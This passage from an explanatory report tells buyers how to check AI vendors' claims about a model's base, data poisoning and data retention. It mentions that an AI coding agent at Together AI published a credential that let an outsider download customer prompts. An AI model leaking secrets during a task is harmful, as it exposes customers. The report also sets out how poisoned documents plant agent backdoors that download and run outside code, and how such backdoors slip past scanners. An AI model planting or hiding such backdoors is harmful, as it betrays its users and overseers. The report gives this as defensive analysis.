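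They tried the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face, in two benchmarks. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found the parent for 80% to 90% of real descendants (its recall). These figures are for a tester who has no particular parent in mind and picks the most likely one from a list. When the tester already suspected one parent, precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same. Choosing prompts on which the candidate models disagree cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500.

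The correction accounts only for chance. A significant result means the suspect model resembles the alleged parent more than it resembles any of the controls, which can happen for reasons other than descent. Using more prompts makes this problem worse, because the test starts to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts and fell beyond that.

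The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied benchmark. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will look as if it was derived from any other coding model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false match of this kind between two models from Pythia, an open family whose developers published the training data. The two were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on only 77%. The closest of ten controls reached 65%, so the test would have wrongly indicated that one Pythia model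 was derived from the other, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from the shared training collection, which probably raised the agreement, but a vendor accused of copying could reasonably raise the same objection about any two models trained on similar data.

### Shared mistakes

Buyers usually use a model through a chat interface, which adds hidden formatting to each message. This formatting can change the first word of an answer without changing the answer's substance. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) evaluated Nikolić and colleagues' test on 770 pairs of models, querying each model through its recommended interface. The test had an AUC of 0.556. The AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When every model received plain text without chat formatting, the AUC was 0.988. The test's good results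 therefore may not carry over to a commercial chat service.

Stemma avoids the problem by asking multiple-choice questions and comparing which option the models choose, however they word the answer. Its name comes from stemmatics, the study of how manuscripts descend from one another, in which scholars look for variants that copyists passed on. Stemma looks for inherited mistakes. The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam for language models, and keeps 40 that meet four conditions:

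- The alleged parent gives the same answer in nearly any order of the options.
- It prefers that answer by a clear margin, so a little further training is unlikely to change it.
- The answer is wrong according to the exam's key, since most capable models share the right answers.
- An unrelated model seldom gives the same wrong answer.

The tester then asks the suspect model each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time (160 queries in total), and calculates how often its answer matches the parent's. In one demonstration, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the same company that the researchers class as unrelated, matched on 10.

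Across the 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it detected 87.8% of related pairs. It detected 93.5% on chat models to which the researchers had added role instructions, retrieved documents or unusual sampling settings, as a vendor might. A 1% false alarm rate is low when a buyer checks one suspected parent, but not when they search through many models. If the errors were independent, a buyer who compared a product with 50 unrelated models would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match.

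The tester needs the probabilities that the alleged parent gives to each option, so the parent must be open-weight or the tester must be its developer. The suspect only has to answer in text. Zhang, Safronov and Martin assume that the vendor hasn't altered the suspect to evade the test, but the questions come from a public exam, so a vendor could train its model to answer them differently. They also count two models in the same family as related, including merged models and distilled ones, which are trained on another model's outputs. A match therefore doesn't show which model came first or whether the vendor started from the other model's weights. The researchers advise against basing an accusation on the score alone.

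### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test checks whether one model carries a trace of the order in which another was trained on its data, so it does not depend on how similar the two models are. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a model made from another inherits this faint pattern. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an independently trained model would not reflect the same order, even if its developer used exactly the same documents.

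The tester takes a large sample of the alleged parent's training examples and measures how probable the suspect finds each one. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the tester subtracts the corresponding figure for an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is a rank correlation:

> correlation between [log probability under the suspect − log probability under the reference] and [position in the parent's training order]

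If the suspect model is independent and the shuffle was random, the expected correlation is zero and the tester can calculate the false alarm rate exactly. The correlations in descendants were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but hundreds of thousands of examples were enough to distinguish them from chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family with published data, and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

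The test also distinguishes between the sibling Pythia models that look like parent and child when a tester compares their answers. The table gives p-values for four models against two training orders.

| Model | Order of the full collection | Order of the collection without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 10⁻²³ | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia-2.8B-deduped | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
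| OLMo-7B (unrelated) | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The third row shows an unexpected mismatch. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on the deduplicated collection, but it shows traces of training on the full one. Researchers had been using this model to study training, and the most likely explanation is a mislabelled file. A signature on that file would have been valid even though the file's stated history was wrong.

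Few buyers could run this test because it requires the alleged parent model's training data in the order it was used, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a result. Ideally, the suspect model's API would also report token probabilities. If it returns only text, the tester can estimate them from the words the model produces. With 3 million prompts and one answer per prompt, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical audit would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for a small OpenAI model. By their calculation, the audit would take about 56 million tiny requests, so a vendor's rate limits might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

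The developer of the alleged parent model can even run the test on text that someone else has published, without access to the suspect model. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens, while another needs only a few hundred but requires the developer to repeat the last part of its own model's training several times on reshuffled data.

### Whether particular documents were in the training data

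If the base model is known, a tester can use membership inference to try to determine whether the vendor fine-tuned it on a certain set of documents. A model usually predicts text better after training on it, so the tester measures how well the model predicts a document and infers that the document was in the training data if the score is unusually high.

It's hard to tell whether a score is unusually high. A model can easily predict a boilerplate legal clause whether or not it has seen that copy of it. To know the false alarm rate, the tester would need the score from the same model trained without the document, and that model doesn't exist. Comparing the document with newer text, which the model can't have seen, doesn't solve the problem, because writing from different years differs in subject and style. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving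 Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) cites this missing baseline as the reason such tests can't provide sound proof that a vendor used particular data. Audits of whether a vendor has deleted data from a trained model also lack this baseline.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by marking documents before anyone can train on them. A trusted third party generates, say, 100 random marks. The owner of the documents picks one at random, leaves the other 99 unused, and records the choice in a cryptographic commitment so that it can't be changed later. Each mark is a sequence of invisible Unicode characters in two parts, a cue and a reply. The owner scatters these characters between the words so that the cue in one passage is followed by the reply in the next.

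To test a model, the owner sends it passages that contain the cue and counts how often it returns the invisible reply. The owner repeats this with each of the 99 unused marks in the same passages, which provides a baseline that ordinary membership inference lacks. If the vendor never trained on the documents, the chosen mark is no more likely than any other to get the highest count, so the chance that it comes first and raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

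Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on blog posts, poems and news articles. In each set of 1,000 documents, 40 or 60 carried a mark. The test detected 96.7% of the marks, and in more than 100,000 prompts, no model gave the reply tied to an unused mark. Detection depended more on the number of marked documents than on their share of the total. The reply hardly ever appeared with ten marked blog posts or poems, but 40 marked documents could be enough even among many thousands.

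A buyer could use such marks to check whether a vendor trained on its documents. If the vendor promised not to, a returned reply is strong evidence that it broke the promise. A returned reply is also evidence that a vendor paid to fine-tune a model on the documents did so. However, somebody could copy marked text into other data, and the vendor might have trained on that without using the original documents. A missing reply is weaker evidence in both cases because, although the marks survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, a vendor that knows about them can strip invisible characters from its training data. Li and colleagues studied only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and don't claim that the method works for pretraining, the initial stage in which a base model learns from a vast body of text.

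### Auditing a whole dataset from outside

Most data owners haven't marked their data in advance. In *Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026), Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues tried to find out how much an outsider can learn about unmarked data by pooling weak evidence from many documents.

In this test, a model predicts a word in a document twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to help the model predict the right word when the text is unfamiliar, but tend to hinder it when the model has memorised the text. The prediction changes at only about one position in ten, so the tester concentrates on positions where the document and the extracts share wording. The dataset's score depends on how many changes were for the worse. With 100 documents and 16 positions in each, an audit takes at most 3,200 requests.

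On 11 open-weight base models with known training data, the test distinguished datasets the model had seen from ones it hadn't with an AUC of 0.952. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 89% of the seen datasets. Two simple membership inference methods based on the model's token probabilities had AUCs of only about 0.59 and 0.60. However, the unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training, so some of the separation may reflect the age of the text.

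The results on commercial models were much worse. Lau and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, and none of them clearly separated datasets they had probably seen from ones published in 2026. The interface was part of the problem, because the test requires the model to continue a document rather than reply to it. The test uses prefill, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer, but the two Claude models still responded as an assistant 93% of the time and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Some vendors have since removed prefill from their newer models, so the test can't be run on those models in its present form.

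A vendor could restore that kind of access, at least for auditors. Another limit is that a very capable model predicts familiar kinds of text correctly with or without the extracts, so few answers change and the test yields little evidence. Lau and colleagues expect such tests to lose sensitivity as models improve, and say that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a vendor trained on specific data.

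### How the base of Composer 2 came out

People discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 because the model's name was visible in traffic from Cursor's software. If Cursor had renamed the model in its requests, customers would have had to rely on statistical tests like those above.

The tests might not have worked. Kimi's weights are public, so a customer could have used Stemma with Kimi as the alleged parent. But Cursor did a great deal of further training, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy modification can erase the similarity that descent tests look for. Stemma's benchmark also contains no models with more than 14 billion parameters. Traces of training order may last longer. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a finished Pythia model still carried traces of the data order from the first half of its training, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Moonshot could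 have run that test if it had kept its training order and could get enough answers from Composer 2. A customer would have needed Moonshot's data to run it.

The reports also disagree about how much of Composer 2 came from Kimi. eWeek puts the share at a quarter of the computing, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) puts it at a quarter of the pretraining, which is only one stage of making a model. A descent test could support the claim that Kimi was the base, but no outside test can measure either share.

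Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, was also built on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on deeplearning.ai. By November 2026 the model's origin had become a political matter. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". A buyer that restricts where its models come from needs the vendor to name the base of each new version, since a product can keep its name while its base changes.

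### What no outside test recovers

All of these tests work only if the tester suspects a particular parent model or has the documents that the vendor may have used. If the real parent is a private model that nobody outside the vendor has seen, the tester can't include it in the comparison. If the vendor bought a dataset that the tester has never heard of, the tester can't check for it.

A tester might find strong evidence that the imaginary legal assistant descends from Llama. A publisher that had marked its documents might show that the vendor also trained on its books, which would refute the claim that the vendor used only court records. If the publisher finds nothing, the claim could still be false, because the vendor may have trained on another publisher's books or removed the marks.

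The training steps are even harder to recover than the data. A vendor may have trained the model on another model's answers, merged it with a third model or rewarded it for pleasing human raters, and may have combined these steps in any order. Different histories can produce models that behave almost identically, so behaviour alone can't identify which steps the vendor took. Only the vendor's records contain the full list of steps. A legally required summary of the training data may disclose part of that list, and cryptographic proofs of training could in principle tie the records to the finished weights, but both need the vendor's cooperation.

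## Checking claims of resistance to data poisoning

A buyer who has identified a model's base may still not know whether someone poisoned its training data. Vendors make claims such as "Our models resist data poisoning", which can mean that the vendor screened the training data, that the finished model contains no backdoor, or that the training method limits the effect of poisoned data. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

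| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We screened the training data | Which data the filters covered, and what share of deliberately planted poison they caught | The base model's developer may have used other data |
| The finished model contains no backdoor | Scans of the model on sale, with detection rates for each kind of backdoor | The model may contain a kind that the scanner can't find |
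| Our training method limits what poison can do | Experiments that poison the training on purpose and measure what survives | A real attacker may use a different kind of poison |

### Why percentages mislead

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

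The researchers measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. The researchers found the same when they planted a different backdoor by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama.

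This undermines any claim that rests on the percentage of data screened. Suppose a vendor says it screened 99.9% of a 260-billion-token training set. The remaining 0.1% is 260 million tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents contained only about 420,000. The unscreened data could hold about 600 times that much poison, and an attacker who guesses which sources the vendor skips can put all of their poison there.

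Screening everything doesn't settle the matter either, because filters miss things. If an attacker plants *n* documents and the filter catches a share *r* of them, *n*(1 − *r*) get through. To leave no more than 100 out of 2,500, the filter has to catch 96%. Out of 25,000, it has to catch 99.6%. (Even 100 is not a safe level, only the number that failed for one backdoor in one experiment.)

A stricter filter also throws away more good text. In a collection of 200 million documents, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 200,000 harmless ones. If the collection held 250 poisoned documents and the filter caught them all, about one in every 800 flagged documents would be poisoned. The buyer therefore needs to know how much planted poison the filter catches and how many harmless documents it flags. Records of the training data can show which sources the vendor used, but they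 don't include these figures.

### What later training leaves behind

A vendor may reply that later training on clean data removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a different backdoor from the gibberish one. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and so didn't draw a general rule. They also didn't test whether any of their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

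Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an outsider's program when the trigger appeared.

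They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which can turn up in the user's own request. The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, using the stronger of the two poison designs they tested.

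| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on preferred answers | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
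| Rare string, single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean training did not remove the backdoor and mostly made it visible, because the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests. In one of the three file-path runs, the 32-try figure was only 1.3% after pretraining, but all three runs ended at about 88% or higher. A vendor that tested only its base model could have reported a reassuring number for a model that later became dangerous.

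The choice of measure matters almost as much. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent meets many requests and an attacker needs only one success. That figure is reasonable for judging the threat, but a buyer comparing two vendors should check that both report the same measure, since the same model scores 93% on one and 51% on the other.

The attack also succeeded more often in larger models. For the file path, the final 32-try success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. If the trend continues, commercial models would be at least as vulnerable. However, the largest model had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and three model sizes are too few to show whether the trend continues.

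Together, the two studies do not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial agent. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents for their main result. They also tried 2,500, or 0.0005% of the text, with the rare string. The finished agent then issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. The backdoor survived, but the exact rates are unreliable because this was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%.

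Ordinary quality tests would not have detected the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the planted command. A vendor's good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that its training was clean.

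### The size of the search

To show that a finished model has no backdoor, a tester would have to rule out every possible trigger. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible triggers is

> 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A backdoor with a single three-token trigger responds to only one of 125 trillion possible phrases, so random probing is very unlikely to find it. A million random probes cover less than one in a hundred million of them, and trying them all at 1,000 requests a second would take about 4,000 years. If a million random probes produce no bad behaviour, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 phrases in a million trigger it, but can't rule out a backdoor this rare.

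The real search can be easier than this, because triggers are often imprecise. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that parts of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester needs at most 50,000 tries. But a tester can't count on triggers being imprecise, because the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues seldom reacted to a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses.

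The search can also be harder because a trigger doesn't have to be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. The size of such a search can't be estimated by counting phrases. The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it writes slightly insecure code.

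### Scanners that need the model's files

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that avoids most of the search. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this under 510 settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
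2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep fragments that recur in about a third or more of it.
3. Cut these fragments into candidate triggers, put each in front of a few ordinary questions, and keep the ten with the most suspicious scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of more questions and check whether any of them drastically changes the answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a real trigger:

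> score = average over the questions of [*a* × attention paid to the candidate + *b* × uncertainty about the answer + *c* × log-likelihood of the normal answer]

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of the text when it processes another. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the question, so attention from the question's words to the trigger is low. The model's output also becomes unusually predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

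The researchers tried the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that made it repeat a fixed sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them. In the other five, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step didn't rank it in the top ten. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

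A tester doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but the last step depends on the kind of harm. For the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how alike the answers became. For insecure code, they ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. Testing for another harm would require a different measure. Every backdoor in the experiment came from fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model memorises 250 documents among billions of tokens of pretraining text well enough to repeat them.

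The scanner reads attention and probabilities from inside the model, so on a hosted model only the vendor or an auditor with access to the weights can run it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for comparing such methods. Some models stop refusing harmful requests after a trigger, some label dangerous messages as safe, and others turn negative in tone, in general or about one named person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

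The simplest method in their comparison was the most successful. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. The result shows that a tester who tries the right string will often notice, but finding that string is much harder. A tester could try every individual token in a vocabulary but, by the arithmetic above, not every longer phrase. Three methods that search for a trigger by following the model's gradients (calculations of which changes to the input would most increase the bad behaviour) never recovered the planted one.

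They mostly found jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that defeat a model's safety training but that nobody planted. A typical random string made one Llama model comply with 53% of harmful requests. A string that produces bad behaviour is therefore a reason not to deploy the model as it stands, but it does not prove sabotage.

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues used a measure from inside the model. They took the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request and calculated how strongly small changes to the input alter the way that signal depends on the weights. For each candidate string they then computed

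> ratio = (this sensitivity with the string added) / (this sensitivity without it)

Planted triggers tended to suppress the sensitivity, with ratios below about 0.8, while most jailbreak strings did not. Filtering on this difference removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. The researchers still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

When a trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, it may be easier for a tester to set off but can be hard to identify. One ToxScreen model learned to misbehave at various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it misbehaved just as readily at the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Such spillover gives a tester more ways to expose the behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the planted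 behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A search for hidden loyalties, in which a model secretly favours a certain person or organisation, would face the same difficulty.

Vendors may also mention probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes recognised triggered behaviour in a test model with an AUC above 0.99, without having seen the trigger. This excellent score is for detecting triggered behaviour as it happens, so a vendor could use a probe to monitor live traffic. However, a probe can't find the trigger beforehand, and it has nothing to detect in a test without any triggered requests.

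### Poison without a trigger

Some poisoned models need no trigger phrase. For example, an attacker may want a model to mention a certain name whenever it writes a poem, so the task itself sets off the behaviour. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the Microsoft scanner, as released, on 18 models with this kind of poison. It flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of eight clean models.

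The memorisation step worked. The text that the scanner extracted from all 18 models contained fragments of the planted content, and in seven cases the planted content itself reached the list of ten candidates. But the last step checks whether adding a candidate to a prompt changes the answers, and these models had no trigger to add. The scanner failed at a task it wasn't designed for, since its developers describe fixed triggers as their main concern. A vendor whose model was poisoned this way could still pass the scan and advertise the model as "free of poisoning".

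The same researchers also tested the scanner on four models that did have a trigger, and it caught two. Four models are too few to contradict the original result of 36 out of 41, but scanners tend to score worse when people other than their developers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an older scanner called BAIT, which looks for backdoors with a fixed output. It caught between 43% and 92% of the poisoned models, depending on the model family, which was less than its developers had reported.

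Checks that rely on a model repeating memorised training data can also miss a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered the backdoor.

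### Scanning from outside

A buyer with only black-box access can still test for particular kinds of poison. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that does this for models that complete code. CodeScan looks for the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write, rather than for the trigger, because a poisoned model given the first token of that code tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

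The tester names a type of vulnerability, such as switching off the check of a website's security certificate, and collects 20 pieces of unfinished code that a sound model would complete safely. CodeScan adds one token from a vocabulary to the end of each piece and has the model continue. Variable names and file names differ between the results, so CodeScan reduces each line to its grammatical structure before comparing them. If many of the results share a structure, another language model (GPT-5 mini in the experiments) judges whether the shared code contains the vulnerability. If it doesn't, CodeScan moves on to the next token.

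Yan and colleagues tested 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters and the largest with 34 billion. In the main comparison, across three types of vulnerability, CodeScan caught every poisoned model and flagged an average of 7.4% of the clean ones. A scan took just under an hour on average. BAIT flagged about 70% of the clean models in the same comparison because it looks for repeated text, and harmless code is often repetitive too.

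These are strong results for black-box access, but they cover only the vulnerabilities the tester thought to name. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was 1% to 5% poison. The method also needs a service that continues the buyer's text from exactly where it stops, which many chat services don't do.

For models without a trigger, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea propose a method that compares the fine-tuned model with its base. The tester measures how far the two models' next-token predictions diverge on each of 141 tasks, such as writing verse or summarising a dialogue. Fine-tuning also changes predictions for harmless reasons, so the tester then collects answers from both models on only the three tasks with the largest differences. The method flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

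The method flagged the model and named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It did better on attacks that worked. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task, and the method got 45 of these right. Surprisingly, internal access didn't improve the shortlist. When the researchers compared the two models' internal activity instead of their predictions, the poisoned task made the shortlist for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for the black-box measure.

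The method can miss poisoning when the poisoned task is not on the list. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea removed that task, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. An attacker can also rotate between several names for the same thing so that no single name appears often enough to be detected. The buyer needs to query the base model and see probabilities for at least the five most likely tokens from both models, so a vendor can prevent the check by not naming its base model or by withholding those probabilities.

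### A proof that some backdoors stay hidden

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that black-box testing can't find, so better scanners will not remove every limit on detection. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, and misbehaves only if it does. Nobody can produce such an input without the key, so no feasible number of queries will reveal a difference between the altered model and the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which everyday internet security also assumes.

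Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check, but the researchers also showed that a different backdoor can escape even an auditor who has all of the weights and the training data. They showed this only for certain classifiers built on random features, which are far simpler than large language models. The attacker must control the random numbers used in training, and the result assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

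Both results assume that the attacker trains the model. Someone who only posts poisoned documents on the web has much less control, and the proofs don't show that they could plant an undetectable backdoor. The proofs do show that no black-box test can certify a model from an untrusted developer as free of backdoors. More access from the vendor could let a scanner detect many ordinary backdoors, but the limit on black-box tests is mathematically proven.

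### What a buyer can ask for

Since nobody can show that a model has no backdoor, a buyer does better to ask how good the vendor is at catching one. The vendor can find out with a planted-poison drill, in which it poisons its own process on purpose, with something harmless, and counts what gets through. A useful drill covers all three of the claims that vendors run together:

- **Screening.** A separate team slips marked documents into the incoming data without telling the people who run the filters. The vendor reports how many the filters caught and how much clean text they threw away.
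- **Training.** The vendor trains a test model on data that still contains some of the poison and reports how often the backdoor works after each stage, up to and including the last.
- **Scanning.** The scanning team receives a mixture of poisoned and clean models without knowing which is which. The vendor reports the detection rate for each kind of backdoor, along with the false alarm rate.

None of this should involve the model on sale, and a vendor can publish the results without revealing its filters or its triggers.

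The cost is modest for a company that trains models. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their 117 models in about 2,800 hours on a single high-end chip, which would cost about $8,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. Hu and colleagues' smallest model took about 420 chip-hours to pretrain, or about $1,300 at the same price. However, testing only a small model may make the vendor's defenses look stronger than they are, because Hu and colleagues' backdoors worked better in larger models. The buyer should therefore ask for results at several model sizes to see how they change with size.

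A vendor that only fine-tunes another developer's model can run the drill on its own data and scans, but not on the base model's pretraining. For pretraining, it should either pass on the original developer's results or state that it has none.

Buyers can also limit the damage from a poisoned model. Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions the more practical defence, because a backdoor designed to run a command must eventually run it, whatever the trigger. A buyer can confine the agent to an isolated machine, allow only listed commands and require a person to approve risky ones. These measures work even if the vendor's claim is false, but they do little against a model that inserts subtle flaws into code or gives biased advice.

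When the drill results arrive, the breakdown by type of poisoning matters more than the overall detection rate. In an invented example, a vendor's scanners catch 36 of 60 poisoned models, or 60%, and flag 2 of 60 clean ones. They catch 29 of the 30 poisoned models with a fixed trigger phrase but only 7 of the 30 without one, a gap that resembles the one Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea found. A clean scan by this vendor is some reassurance to a buyer who mainly fears a secret phrase that unlocks an agent, but it is almost no evidence that the model doesn't quietly favour one supplier's products.

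## Checking data retention claims

A vendor can serve the right model, trained on clean data, and still keep the prompts it receives. Together AI passed every test that Gao and colleagues ran on its Llama services in 2024. In November 2026, it disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that prompts from June and July had leaked. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and put them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Together had authorised the collection, and customers could not have detected the copies from the models' answers.

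### The copies a request can leave

"We don't keep your data" can refer to several kinds of copy, which have different purposes and often different rules.

| Copy | Why it exists | What to ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Filters and staff look for misuse | Does it hold the text itself, and for how long? |
| Application state, such as uploaded files and saved conversations | A later request needs it | Which features store it even under zero data retention (ZDR)? |
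| Cache | It saves repeating the same computation | When does it expire? |
| Backup | It lets the vendor recover from a failure | Does a deletion reach old backups? |
| Supplier's log | Another company handled the request | Does the same promise bind that company? |
| Legal hold | A court may need the evidence | Which copies would exist for a court to freeze? |
| Training data | The vendor wants to improve its models | Does the customer have to opt in or opt out? |

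OpenAI's developer documentation shows that a vendor can offer different levels of data retention. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes nearly all customer content from the abuse logs but still lets the customer use features that store data. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also turns off a storage option in the main request types, even if the customer enables it in a request. *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) lists conversation threads and vector stores (searchable collections of document extracts) among the data that OpenAI may still store under ZDR, and states that ordinary ChatGPT users can't get ZDR.

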